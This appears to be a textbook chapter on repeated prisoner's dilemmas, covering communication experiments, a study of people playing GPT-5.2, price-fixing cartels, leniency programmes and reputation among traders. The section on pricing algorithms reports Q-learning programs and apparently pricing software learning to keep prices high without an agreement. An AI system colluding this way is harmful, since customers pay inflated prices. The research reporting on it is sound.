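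The conversations were simple. About half of the players proposed that both cooperate, and nearly every pair had heard the proposal before choosing. Fewer than one in ten suggested that both defect. Even fewer made threats or planned what to do if something went wrong.

### How confident a chat makes people

Andres (2023), in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, built a threshold for games with conversation. Andres starts from the risk-dominance condition but replaces the even chance of a cooperative partner with p, a player's confidence after talking. Grim trigger is then the better choice when

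**δ ≥ [p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S)] / [p(T − P) + (1 − p)(P − S)].**

If p is 1, the terms with S, the payoff for cooperating alone, disappear and the formula becomes the grim-trigger condition, while a p of one half gives the risk-dominance condition. Andres assumes that a chat leaves p between one half and 1. Cooperation then needs less patience than it would without talk, but S still matters because some doubt remains.

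To test this, Andres had 132 students in Potsdam play five games each with δ at 0.75. T was 100, R was 90 and P was 80. S was 70 for some students and 0 for others. The grim-trigger threshold is 0.5 in both versions. When S is 70, cooperating with a defector loses a player only 10 points, so a player needs to be just 33 per cent sure that the partner will cooperate, compared with 80 per cent when S is 0. Some pairs had a 60-second chat before the first round. After choosing, students estimated how likely their partner was to cooperate. The table gives the first-round results from the fifth game.

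| | Confidence needed | Average confidence | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **S = 70, no chat** | 33% | 41% | 53% |
| **S = 70, chat** | 33% | 82% | 100% |
| **S = 0, no chat** | 80% | 16% | 19% |
| **S = 0, chat** | 80% | 68% | 70% |

Chat greatly increased both confidence and cooperation, and S continued to matter, as Andres predicted. In the first game, students in the last row's condition were 85 per cent confident on average, and 87 per cent of them cooperated. Both figures fell as students met partners who agreed to cooperate and then didn't.

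The students' reported confidence is weaker evidence than their choices, because they reported it after choosing and earned nothing for accuracy. Someone who had just cooperated may have wanted to sound trusting. The formula also can't predict much until someone has measured p, which probably depends on the kind of conversation. Andres suggests that p is typically three quarters. The threshold is then 0.57 when S is 70 and 0.79 when S is 0, so grim trigger would narrowly fail the test in the second version, where 70 per cent of students still cooperated at the end.

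Conversation may be especially useful in larger groups, where each player has to rely on several partners. Because all the players read the same promises, their decisions are no longer independent. Boczon and colleagues, whose experiments included groups of four, found that the belief threshold stopped predicting cooperation once players had an explicit way to coordinate. This seems to conflict with Andres's finding that S still matters after a chat. Both results fit the theory if coordination in Boczon's study removed nearly all doubt about what the others would do, while a minute's chat with a stranger in Andres's study only reduced it.

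### Talking after something has gone wrong

Early cooperation doesn't last by itself when the results players see can be wrong. In the Konstanz experiment, at least one of the two results is wrong in 19 per cent of rounds, so a pair can expect its first wrong result in about the fifth round. The next table shows how far cooperation fell between the first and eleventh rounds, averaged over all seven games.

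| What players could see | One chat | Chat before every round |
|---|---|---|
| **Real choices and results** | 10 points | no fall |
| **Both results** | 31 points | 8 points |
| **Only the result they received** | 35 points | less than 1 point |

When players could see each other's actual choices, they could tell an accident from a betrayal, and a single conversation kept cooperation fairly stable. Most pairs who couldn't see those choices had agreed to cooperate but hadn't agreed on how to respond to a bad result.

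Private monitoring causes the most confusion. Suppose A makes an effort but B still receives poor work. B doesn't know whether A was careless, and A doesn't know that the work was poor. If B retaliates in the next round, A sees what looks like an unprovoked defection and may retaliate in turn. If they can talk before the next round, B can say that the work was poor and A can reply that it was an accident.

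Under private monitoring, players who had received a bad result reported it in the later chats 45 per cent of the time. Players whose choice had reached their partner as a defection claimed to have cooperated 31 per cent of the time, and three quarters of these claims were true. After a first bad result, pairs stopped chatting about other things. They compared results, said they were disappointed, and sometimes accused each other of cheating, but even then they said little about punishment.

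The published version of the study, *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (2024), distinguishes a chat at the start, which reduces doubt about what the partner will do, from later chats, which reduce doubt about what the partner has already done. Players need the later chats only when they can't observe their partner's actions.

The researchers decided which pairs could talk and when, so the differences between conditions show the effect of having a chat, but not which messages caused it. In the later rounds, most kinds of message had no detectable link with whether the writer then cooperated. The advantage of repeated chat was also less certain in the last three games than over all seven. Under public monitoring, cooperation fell by 36 points with one chat and 13 with repeated chat, but the statistical test for a difference in stability was inconclusive.

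### When an excuse is believable

In *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2016) adapted the Harvard experiment on accidental defections, in which a computer reversed one move in eight. They had some of their 312 participants in Nottingham send either "I chose A" (cooperate) or "I chose B" (defect) with each move. The partner saw the message and the resulting move, but not the move the player had chosen. A player who cooperated lost 2 points, and the partner gained either 3 or 4.

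| | First-round cooperation without messages | First-round cooperation with messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner gets 4** | 47% | 60% |
| **Partner gets 3** | 39% | 28% |

Messages helped when cooperation was worth more. In that version, a simple strategy such as grim trigger could sustain cooperation in equilibrium despite the errors. In the other version it could not, and messages may have done harm. However, the fall from 39 to 28 per cent was only borderline significant, and the difference over all rounds was small.

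People who chose to defect were about equally honest in the two versions, admitting it in around 60 per cent of their messages. But a partner can't see whether a defection was chosen, so when it comes with a claim of cooperation, the partner has to guess whether the claim is true.

When cooperating gave the partner 4 points, players chose to cooperate and said so in 44 per cent of their choices. One in eight of these came out as a defection by accident, which is between 5 and 6 per 100 choices. In another 22 per cent of choices, players chose to defect and claimed to have cooperated, and most of these, about 19 per 100 choices, showed up as defections. So when a defection showed up and the player claimed to have cooperated, the claim was usually a lie. In the data, 24 per cent of these claims were true, compared with 8 per cent when cooperating gave the partner 3 points. Defectors lied no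 more often in the 3-point version, but players cooperated less, so there were fewer honest mistakes.

The Konstanz players faced the same problem, but when they claimed after a bad result that they had cooperated, between 75 and 84 per cent of the claims were true. Nearly everyone in those games was cooperating, so a bad result was usually an accident. The Konstanz players could also choose whether to offer an explanation, whereas players in Nottingham had to send one of two messages every time, so someone who wanted to defect quietly could not stay silent.

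Participants in Nottingham took a partner's previous round into account when responding to an excuse. In the version where cooperation was worth more, they cooperated 52 per cent of the time after an apparent accident if the partner had cooperated and claimed to cooperate in the round before. They cooperated only 16 per cent of the time if the partner had defected and given the same excuse in both rounds.

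### Does forgiveness weaken the threat?

Talking after a defection has looked useful so far, but game theorists had reason to expect it to make cooperation harder. Once someone has defected, carrying out grim trigger's threat of permanent defection hurts the victim too. If the players can talk, they both gain by agreeing to start again, so a player who expects that agreement has no punishment to fear for defecting.

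The table shows the effect for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a δ of 0.8. It compares what A can expect from cooperating throughout and from defecting once, depending on how the players respond.

| | A's expected total |
|---|---|
| **A never defects** | 15 |
| **A defects, and both then defect for ever** | 9 |
| **A defects, and they agree to start again at once** | 17 |
| **A defects, cooperates for one round while B defects, and then they start again** | 14.6 |

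The threat of permanent defection deters a player from defecting, but defecting becomes profitable if the players can then agree to start afresh immediately. In 1989, Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin proposed that economists take seriously only arrangements that survive such renegotiation. They called an arrangement weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a point where both players would rather be at another point in the same arrangement. Grim trigger, which punishes any defection with permanent defection, fails this test because both players would rather return to the beginning than continue the punishment.

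The arrangement in the last row passes. The offender does penance by cooperating for one round while the victim defects. The victim earns 5 points in that round, so doesn't want to skip it. The offender would like to skip it but needs the victim's agreement, and refusing to cooperate only postpones the penance. The threat of penance deters a first defection if the 2 points the offender gains now are no more than δ times the 3 points the offender loses in the next round. This requires a δ of at least two thirds, the same threshold as for tit-for-tat.

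In theory, players who can talk can still sustain cooperation, but they need a punishment that compensates the victim. This is harder to agree on than "we both cooperate", and the chats in Konstanz suggest that few pairs would think of it in advance.

In *Cooperation through communication*, Kagel (2018) let opponents chat freely in repeated games with a known last round. Backward induction predicts that talk will have no effect in such games, yet between 95 and 100 per cent of players cooperated in the first round, whether they played alone or in teams of two. They talked mostly about how much more they could earn by cooperating and hardly mentioned punishment. But when someone defected early in a game, the two sides usually resumed cooperation only after the defector had compensated the victim, a remedy that some players seem to have worked out for themselves.

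Other experimenters have tested this worry more directly, and Dvorak and Fehrler summarise their results. David Cooper and Kai-Uwe Kühn (2014) had players face a dilemma and then play a second game with a good and a bad equilibrium, so that players could deter defection in the first stage by threatening to play the bad equilibrium in the second. If players can talk between the stages, they should agree on the good equilibrium whatever has happened, so the threat should stop working and cooperation should fall. Cooper and Kühn found that it did not. Ola Andersson and Erik Wengström (2012), who also used two stages, found some support for the theory. Messages sent before play worked better when the players could not renegotiate later, and cooperation was slightly lower when they could. Andersson and Wengström restricted what players could say, which may explain part of the difference, since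 Cooper and Kühn found that free conversation led to more cooperation than fixed messages did.

The Konstanz experiment also tests the theory, because some of its players could renegotiate before every round. They forgave, as the theory predicted. Under public monitoring, players who had cooperated and received a bad result cooperated again 43 per cent of the time without chat, 68 per cent with one chat and 79 per cent with chat before every round.

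These response rates can be used to estimate what a player would lose by defecting once and cooperating from then on, assuming the partner has been cooperating and reacts at the average rates for that condition. The immediate gain from defecting is 8 points.

| Points lost later by defecting once | No chat | One chat | Chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public monitoring** | 17 | 6 | 4 |
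| **Private monitoring** | 22 | 8 | 5 |

These figures are rough because they treat a mixed group as if everyone behaved like the average. This exaggerates the losses without chat, where many players defected whatever happened. With repeated chat, however, the estimated loss is well below the gain of 8 points, so a selfish player could probably have profited from an occasional defection, as the theory predicts, but very few players tried this. After cooperating and receiving a good result, players cooperated again in the next round 96 per cent of the time.

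Fear of retaliation therefore can't be the only reason repeated chat worked. Some players may not have noticed a gain of 3 or 4 points among so many errors. Others may have disliked breaking an agreement, as many people do even in one-shot games, or may not have wanted to face their partner's accusations 40 seconds later. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

### Promises and threats with an AI partner

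In 2026, Anwar and Georgalos repeated much of the Konstanz design, but without errors and with most participants playing against OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2, which they knew. The 234 participants, at two British universities, played seven games with δ at 0.8 and payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0. Three groups played GPT-5.2 with no chat, one chat before the first round, or a chat before every round. A fourth group played other participants and chatted with them before every round.

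| | Rounds in which both players cooperated |
|---|---|
| **AI partner, no chat** | 45% |
| **AI partner, one chat** | 81% |
| **AI partner, chat before every round** | 83% |
| **Human partner, chat before every round** | 69% |

Participants cooperated with the AI in 49 per cent of their moves without chat, 84 per cent with one chat, and 85 per cent with a chat before every round. Players had little to repair in later chats. The round results were never misleading, and the AI opened with cooperation in about 90 per cent of games or more in every condition. When cooperation broke down, the participant was nearly always the first to defect.

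Participants cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the model than with another person, but by the last three games this difference was no longer statistically clear. Earlier studies often found that people cooperate less with machines. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that conversation closes this gap. They cite Jacob Crandall and colleagues (2018), who found that even pre-written remarks from a computer player roughly doubled mutual cooperation.

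The participants who chatted with the AI were at Lancaster, while those who played the AI without chat, or played another person, were at Birmingham. Differences between the two groups of students could therefore account for part of the gap between conditions. The researchers considered this unlikely because both laboratories draw on similar undergraduates and used the same software. Location alone could easily explain an effect of 8 points, but an effect of 35 points would be hard to explain that way. The experiment also had no human pairs without chat, so it can't show whether talk helps more with an AI than with a person.

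Anwar and Georgalos also compared what players said with what they did next. Players who promised to cooperate if the other player did kept that promise in 94 per cent of the cases the researchers could check after a single chat, and in 98 per cent with repeated chat. But with repeated chat, players who threatened to punish a defection did so in only half of the 108 cases where the other player defected.

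The paper presents this as a fact about its human participants, but the figures combine both sides of the conversation, and the model wrote nearly all of the relevant messages. With repeated chat, about 560 messages contained a threat, and by the paper's percentages the participants wrote only around 14 of them. They wrote a similarly small share of the conditional promises. The gap between promises and threats is therefore mainly a finding about GPT-5.2 and provides little evidence about whether people keep their word in such games.

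The gap between keeping promises and carrying out threats makes sense whoever is speaking. Keeping a promise to cooperate with a cooperator only continues a profitable arrangement. Carrying out a threat means giving up some of that profit after the damage is done, and a chat before every round lets the offender apologise first. Without chat, the model almost always punished a defection, for 2.4 rounds on average. The theory of renegotiation would predict that chat weakens punishment, though here too the weaker threats did not reduce cooperation overall.

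A partner who threatens to punish but then forgives helps the listener, while one who promises to cooperate but then defects harms them. If people discount a machine's promises from the start, even reliable ones may have less effect. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2023 study by Francesco Bogliacino and colleagues in which AI-generated promises were more frequent than human ones, but each was less likely to be believed. Overall trust was about the same.

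Participants who talked to each other hardly discussed strategy. Their messages had a median length of two words. Forty-five per cent contained a commitment, but none of the 932 messages included a threat or a promise with a condition attached. Even so, Anwar and Georgalos estimate that about 40 per cent of these players followed tit-for-tat and another 28 per cent grim trigger, so many were ready to retaliate without saying so. Among participants who played against the AI with the same chances to talk, the most common strategy was unconditional cooperation, at an estimated 40 per cent. That estimate is uncertain because only 16 per cent of the rounds in that condition followed a defection, and a player's willingness to punish would show only in those rounds.

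## Price-fixing cartels

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to keep prices high, or output low, instead of competing. Firms that sell the same product play a repeated game similar to the one in the Konstanz laboratory, where players talked before playing and nearly always agreed to cooperate. Competition law in most countries forbids firms from discussing prices in this way. Customers pay higher prices when cartel members cooperate, so the law is meant to make the members defect.

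### The pricing game

Suppose two firms, A and B, make an identical product at a cost of £60 a unit. Each month, a hundred customers will pay up to £100 for one unit each. They buy from the cheaper firm, or split equally between the two if the prices are the same. Each firm can charge £100 or £90. The table shows their monthly profits in pounds, with A's profit first.

| | B charges £100 | B charges £90 |
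|---|---|---|
| **A charges £100** | 2,000, 2,000 | 0, 3,000 |
| **A charges £90** | 3,000, 0 | 1,500, 1,500 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, with T at 3,000, R at 2,000, P at 1,500 and S at 0. If the firms can charge any price, they won't stop at £90, because either could then take the whole market at £89. In a one-shot game, they keep undercutting each other until the price is close to cost and neither earns much.

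Free choice of price also makes it more tempting to break an agreement to charge £100. A firm that charges a penny less takes almost the whole £4,000. If the other firm responds by selling at cost for ever, T is the whole monthly profit, R is half of it and P is zero. The grim-trigger condition, δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P), then gives a threshold of 0.5. With n equal firms, R is only 1/n of the profit, so the condition becomes

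**δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.**

Five firms need a δ of 0.8, and fourteen need about 0.93. A firm that discounts future profits at 10 per cent a year has a monthly δ of about 0.99, so even a large cartel should hold together if its members discover cheating within a month.

If a firm can secretly take the whole market for k periods before the others react, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. At the same discount rate, a firm in a two-firm cartel would have to go undetected for more than seven years to gain by cheating, while a firm in a cartel of fourteen would need only about nine months. A firm could not secretly take a whole market for even that long, but it can win a few large customers with a private rebate. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that such secret price cuts were the main threat to a cartel that did not have to worry about new competitors.

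### Price wars when nobody has cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members can't see one another's output. They all see the market price, but a low price could mean that someone has produced too much or that demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all spend a fixed number of periods producing as much as they would without a cartel, and then go back to restricting output.

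A simplified version with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows how long these price wars must last. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the price falls below the trigger in 10 per cent of rounds when both firms cooperate and 60 per cent when one defects. Defecting immediately gains a firm 2 points but makes a price war much more likely.

| Length of a price war | Expected later loss from defecting once |
|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.83 |
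| 2 rounds | 1.46 |
| 3 rounds | 1.96 |
| 4 rounds | 2.36 |

A firm gains 2 points by defecting and loses more than that only if the price war that follows lasts at least four rounds, so the firms have to fight for four rounds each time. Neither firm then cheats, but weak demand still sets off a war after ten cooperative rounds on average. The firms spend 29 per cent of their time fighting and average 2.43 points a round, instead of the 3 they would earn without price wars.

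Each firm knows that the other had no reason to cheat and that weak demand caused the low price. They still start a price war, because if they ignored low prices, each could cheat without risk and would start to do so. Better information reduces the losses from these wars. If defection pushed the price below the trigger 90 per cent of the time, wars of two rounds would be long enough to deter cheating, and the average would rise to 2.67.

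In Green and Porter's model, repeated price wars help keep a cartel going. Economists had usually taken such wars as a sign that the cartel was failing, and some had concluded that the authorities did not need to intervene.

### The railway cartel of the 1880s

Green and Porter thought American railways in the 1880s fitted their model well. The Joint Executive Committee set rates and market shares for the three to five railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. It could do so openly because Congress did not pass the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, until 1890.

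Robert Porter studied 328 weeks of the cartel's rates and shipments, from January 1880 to April 1886. He asked whether costs and demand alone could explain the movements in rates, or whether the railways had also switched between cooperating and competing. The data clearly favoured switching. *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) repeated Porter's analysis and compared his estimates with reports in the trade press.

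| Year | Weeks of data | Cooperative weeks, trade press | Cooperative weeks, Porter's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1880** | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| **1881** | 52 | 15 | 26 |
| **1882** | 52 | 48 | 41 |
| **1883** | 52 | 47 | 52 |
| **1884** | 52 | 22 | 33 |
| **1885** | 52 | 12 | 26 |
| **1886** | 16 | 7 | 16 |

The two records differ on many individual weeks, but both show long cooperative periods and repeated breakdowns. In the replication, rates for the same output and time of year were about 45 per cent higher in cooperative weeks according to the trade press record, and about 87 per cent higher according to Porter's. Green and Porter report that Porter's estimates imply roughly one price war a year, lasting about ten weeks.

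The cause of the price wars is harder to establish. In a rival theory from 1986, Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner argued that firms are most tempted to cheat when demand is high now and likely to fall, because cheating then brings a large immediate gain and puts less future profit at risk. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, tested both theories and found some support for Green and Porter's, because breakdowns followed unexpected changes in demand. An unusually large or small share of the traffic for one railway might also have looked like evidence of cheating, but Ellison found little sign that breakdowns followed weeks when this happened.

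Mariuzzo and Walsh reached a similar conclusion from New York grain prices. The cartel tended to break down when those prices differed from what traders had expected. This supports the idea that surprises set off price wars, but not the exact mechanism in the simplest model, where the surprise is a fall in demand. An unexpected jump in the grain price, for example, should have led the railways to carry more grain and charge more for it.

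Porter used official railway rates, which leave out secret discounts, so his data also can't rule out cheating. The trade press reported that members were breaking the agreement.

### The Sugar Institute's weekly meetings

Green and Porter's firms can judge each other's conduct only by the market price. Fourteen American sugar refiners, who together refined nearly all the cane sugar in the United States, tried to learn more by meeting every week. In December 1927 they founded a trade association, the Sugar Institute, which operated until the Supreme Court ruled its practices illegal in 1936. Louis Placé, a vice-president of the Philadelphia refiner McCahan, wrote more than 500 pages of notes on its meetings in 1929 and 1930. He meant them for about six colleagues, and they are unusually frank.

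Genesove and Mullin explain in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* that the Institute's rules made price cuts easier to detect, but did not fix prices, quotas or market shares. Refiners had little to gain from cutting prices openly, because their rivals usually matched an announced cut within minutes and buyers waited to see where prices would settle. The danger was secret discounts, which could take almost any form. A refiner might send a favoured customer good sugar and invoice it as water-damaged, or offer free storage or extra time to pay. The Institute banned or regulated all of these, and required members to report every sale of damaged sugar.

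The rules could be expensive. When large buyers in Buffalo asked for delivery by barge and offered to pay the higher railway rate, the Institute refused, because barge deliveries would have made it easier to hide discounts. Even so, the refiners' margin over the cost of raw sugar rose by 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds. High prices also attracted imports of refined sugar, mostly from Cuba, which rose from less than half a per cent of American consumption to 6 per cent in the Institute's first year and almost 15 per cent in 1933. Coca-Cola, the largest buyer, switched entirely to foreign suppliers.

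Members spent much of their meetings arguing about whether someone had cheated. In March 1929, the refiner American accused another refiner, Federal, of secretly cutting its price by loading barges for free. Federal replied that it sold sugar "free on board", which literally meant that the price included loading. American brought several people to testify that the industry had never understood the phrase that way.

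On another occasion, an investigator produced an invoice that seemed to show the refiner Godchaux selling to Edgar, a Detroit broker the rules forbade members to deal with. Placé examined it and decided that it was only part of Godchaux's bookkeeping. He still suspected that Edgar would end up selling the sugar, but he had no proof, so the Institute told its members that the investigator had made a mistake.

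A refiner that thought a rival had cheated had two reasons to raise the matter before retaliating. The rival might have misread a rule, or an employee might have made a mistake, in which case retaliation would start a pointless fight. And a refiner that retaliated alone could look like a cheat itself. When Godchaux protested against another member's conduct by no longer letting the Institute audit its stocks, the other refiners criticised Godchaux for acting secretly. Members could also avoid suspicion by announcing changes to their terms at a meeting before telling customers.

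Punishments were mild. A refiner caught giving a secret discount usually confessed, made an excuse or blamed a broker, and then stopped. If a violation was open or lasted a long time, other members copied it. For example, when one refiner charged the cheaper barge rate for rail deliveries, the others did the same but did not also cut the price of sugar or offer longer credit. Members reported their undelivered orders every week, so anyone who let customers delay delivery could expect the rest to follow almost immediately. The agreement broke down more generally only in the South, where cheating was widespread and took many forms. By June 1929, an investigator thought the rules were "dead in the water" in Texas.

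This is much closer to a forgiving version of tit-for-tat than to grim trigger. In Green and Porter's model, firms deter cheating by sometimes starting price wars when no one has cheated. The refiners instead tolerated some cheating so that they would seldom punish an innocent member. They did so partly because they sold through brokers, who earned a commission on every sale and could offer discounts that the refiner had not approved. It would also have been hard to make brokers follow the rules one month, ignore them during a price war, and then follow them again.

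The refiners could have used their weekly meetings to renegotiate punishments. But Placé recorded no case in which members withdrew a threat, and nobody proposed meeting less often. As with chat in the laboratory, talking seems to have been worth the risk to the refiners. They may still have chosen mild punishments because they expected to renegotiate harsher ones.

### Sales reports and compensation in the lysine cartel

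In the early 1990s, the five main producers of lysine, an additive that helps pigs and poultry grow, formed a worldwide cartel. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) uses it as one of its main examples. Producers negotiated prices privately with industrial customers, so none of them could see what the others charged or sold. The cartel set price targets and gave each company a sales quota. For 1992, the quotas ranged from 6,000 tons for Cheil to 73,500 tons for the Japanese company Ajinomoto.

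Every month, the companies told an Ajinomoto executive, Kanji Mimoto, how much they had sold. He compiled the figures into "scorecards" for the cartel's quarterly meetings. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from companies that had sold less. This removed much of the benefit of winning extra customers and compensated the companies that had lost them. A citric acid cartel used a similar system. At a meeting in November 1991, its members decided that one company should buy 7,000 tons from another.

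Under the International Steel Agreement of 1926, a country that exceeded its quota paid a fine of four dollars for every extra ton into a common fund, and a country that fell short received two dollars for every missing ton. Like the compensation that players demanded in Kagel's experiments, the fine benefits the other members, so they have no reason to waive it.

But the system gave companies a reason to under-report their sales. Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, about 5 per cent of its 1992 quota, and Cheil later admitted giving misleading figures. Harrington and Skrzypacz ask why companies would tell the truth. Suppose everyone knows that customers will buy 100,000 tons. If one company leaves out 5,000 tons, the reports will total only 95,000. The others can't tell who lied, but they know somebody did, and they can deter lying by agreeing to abandon the cartel whenever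 the reported total falls short.

In practice, companies do not know total demand exactly, so a low total of reported sales might be honest. Harrington and Skrzypacz prove that truthful reporting combined with compensation can still be an equilibrium if demand is not too volatile. There is some evidence that members of real cartels reported honestly. The European Commission compared the sales figures that carbonless paper producers had given one another with their actual sales and found the figures accurate.

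Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna showed in 2016 that unverifiable reports can help a cartel even without compensation. Their argument works because firms charging the same price tend to have good and bad months together. Suppose two firms, A and B, each have high sales half the time, and in 90 per cent of months both have high sales or both have low sales. If A secretly undercuts B, B's chance of low sales rises from 50 to 70 per cent.

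| Rule for starting a price war | Chance of war if both are honest | Chance of war if A undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| **B has low sales** | 50% | 70% |
| **The firms' sales reports differ** | 10% | 30% |

An honest firm's own sales are its best guide to its rival's sales, so it is most likely to avoid a price war if it reports them truthfully. A firm that has undercut its rival would do best to report low sales, but the two reports would still differ 30 per cent of the time. Under either rule, cheating raises the chance of war by 20 percentage points, but comparing reports causes far fewer wars between honest firms. The reports therefore make monitoring more accurate, even though they are only cheap talk about past sales.

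### Offering immunity to the first firm that confesses

The meetings and scorecards that hold a cartel together also produce evidence and witnesses. Many competition authorities try to exploit this with leniency programmes, in which the first firm to confess avoids a fine, much as prosecutors reward informers in criminal cases.

Suppose each of two cartel members faces a £100 million fine if convicted. If neither confesses, the authority has a 10 per cent chance of convicting them. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first. The table shows A's expected fine in millions of pounds.

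| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 10 | 100 |
| **A confesses** | 0 | 50 |

If the firms consider only the fines, confessing is the dominant strategy, although both would be better off if both stayed silent. Without leniency, a firm that confessed would pay the full £100 million, so it would have no reason to go to the authority.

A working cartel also earns profits that its members would lose by confessing. If A's share of the future profits is worth £30 million, A expects to gain £20 million if both stay silent and nothing if it alone confesses. Mutual silence and mutual confession are then both equilibria, and A should stay silent only if it is more than about 71 per cent sure that B will. An investigation can destroy that confidence. If it ends the cartel's profits and raises the chance of conviction to 50 per cent, A expects to pay £50 million if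 both stay silent and nothing if it confesses first, so confessing is again dominant. The authority can start a race to confess without a strong case, as long as each firm fears that the other will confess first.

Defence lawyers who trust one another can sometimes slow the race to confess, as they can for individual suspects. But in a cartel of five firms, any of the five boards might lose its nerve, and each knows that only the first firm to confess is sure of full immunity.

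### Does leniency break up cartels?

Giancarlo Spagnolo and other economists have warned that members can use leniency to police a cartel. Suppose A could earn an extra £20 million by secretly undercutting B. Without leniency, B would be fined too if it reported A, but with leniency it can confess without a fine and leave A with a £100 million one. That threat is much more believable than a long price war. It fails if A can confess on the day it cuts its price, because A then keeps the £20 million and gets the immunity. A programme therefore works best if a firm that cheats can easily confess before the firm it undercut does.

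Maria Bigoni and colleagues tested the effects of fines and leniency in a laboratory pricing game in 2012. Fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels, but the cartels that did form charged higher prices. Some players reported a cartel to punish a cheat even though they had to pay a fine themselves. Adding leniency for players who reported deterred more cartels than fines alone, but it also made the surviving ones more stable. Prices fell only when the experimenters paid players to report, because players then reported their cartels systematically.

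Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret because nobody can count the cartels that authorities fail to discover. In 1993, the US Department of Justice made immunity automatic for the first qualifying firm to come forward before an investigation began. Applications for immunity rose from about one a year to about one a month. Nathan Miller analysed American cases from 1985 to 2005 and found that discoveries jumped soon after the change and then fell below their earlier level. This pattern is consistent with the new policy first exposing existing cartels and then discouraging firms from forming new ones. A drop in detection could also explain the later fall, but not the initial jump.

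The lifespan of discovered cartels is a poor measure of an anti-cartel policy's success. Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang pointed out in 2009 that an effective policy causes the weakest cartels to collapse first, so those that authorities discover afterwards may have lasted longer. In the same year, Steffen Brenner found no clear evidence that the European Union's first leniency programme, introduced in 1996, had made cartels less stable.

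Profit margins avoid part of this problem because researchers can observe them whether or not the authorities have found a cartel. Ailin Dong, Massimo Massa and Alminas Žaldokas compared firms across 63 countries that introduced leniency laws at different times between 1990 and 2012. They found that the laws led to more convictions and lower margins. They also found that affected firms merged more often, which can reduce competition without any secret agreement.

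### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Leniency programmes rely on a cartel member confessing to an agreement, but pricing software may be able to keep prices high without one. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues published simulations of Q-learning, a method by which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that have earned the highest rewards. Their programs competed on price and could not exchange messages, but they learned to charge well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, the other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, so it was unclear at the time whether they could do the same in a real market.

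Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), whose work Anwar and Georgalos summarise, compared Q-learning programs with people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both cooperated more when δ or the reward for cooperating was higher, but the programs cooperated less than people when cooperation was risky. Unlike people, the programs rarely used grim trigger, and they often sustained cooperation through win-stay lose-shift, which people hardly ever use. An earlier version of the study had two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 play each other. The two copies cooperated at high rates, but changing δ or the reward made little difference, so their cooperation did not seem to depend on the incentives that matter in the theory.

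The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, many of which seem to have adopted pricing software around 2017. In a 2024 study, Stephanie Assad and colleagues had to infer which stations used it from sudden changes in their pricing. In places with two competing stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. If it had only helped each station judge demand better, a single adopter should have gained too. But the researchers could not observe the algorithms, so they could not show what strategies the software had learned.

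*Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) notes that competition policy, unlike most economic theory, distinguishes explicit collusion, in which firms agree to cooperate, from tacit collusion, in which they cooperate without an agreement. Recent American legal action has focused on competitors that use the same software. In 2024, the Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and in November 2025 it proposed a settlement that would limit RealPage's use of competing landlords' private data. A California law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. Neither measure clearly covers two firms whose separate programs learn to match each other's high prices.

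## Reputation among strangers: medieval traders and eBay

Cartel members deal with the same few rivals month after month, so a firm that loses sales to a cheat can retaliate. But a merchant who buys cloth from a stranger at a fair, or someone who buys a postcard on the online auction site eBay, may never deal with the seller again. Then only later customers can punish the seller, and only if they know what happened.

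### How far the news must travel

Suppose A meets a new partner in every round. Once A has cheated, each later partner hears about it with probability q and defects. Partners who haven't heard cooperate. If A always cooperates, A can expect R / (1 − δ), as in a game with one partner. After cheating once, A's name is already spoiled, so A does best to go on cheating. A earns T now, and in each later round P from an informed partner or T from an uninformed one:

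T + δ[qP + (1 − q)T] / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when R ≥ T − δq(T − P), which rearranges to

**δq ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).**

When q is 1, this is the grim-trigger condition. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, δq must be at least 0.5. If δ is 0.8, q must be at least 0.625, so the news has to reach at least five of every eight later partners.

Delay weakens the threat of punishment here, as it does in a cartel. If A can cheat for k rounds before anyone hears about it, the condition becomes δᵏq ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

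### Why punishing a cheat must not count as cheating

Suppose A cheats B, and A's next partner, C, hears about it. C is supposed to punish A by defecting, but C's later partners may hear only that C defected. If they treat C as a cheat, C has little reason to punish anyone. When δ is 0.8 and every later partner hears of the defection, C gains one point by defecting against a defector, then earns 1 instead of 3 in every later round, an expected loss of 8 points. C therefore does better by cooperating and being cheated, which leaves A unpunished.

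The group therefore needs a rule that distinguishes punishment from cheating. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, analyse one they call adjusted tit-for-tat. A player defects if they followed the rule in the last round and their current partner did not, and cooperates otherwise. Someone who has just cheated must cooperate in the next round while their new partner defects, and then has a clean record again. Two players could agree on the same penance after a defection, but here a stranger imposes it and gains from doing so.

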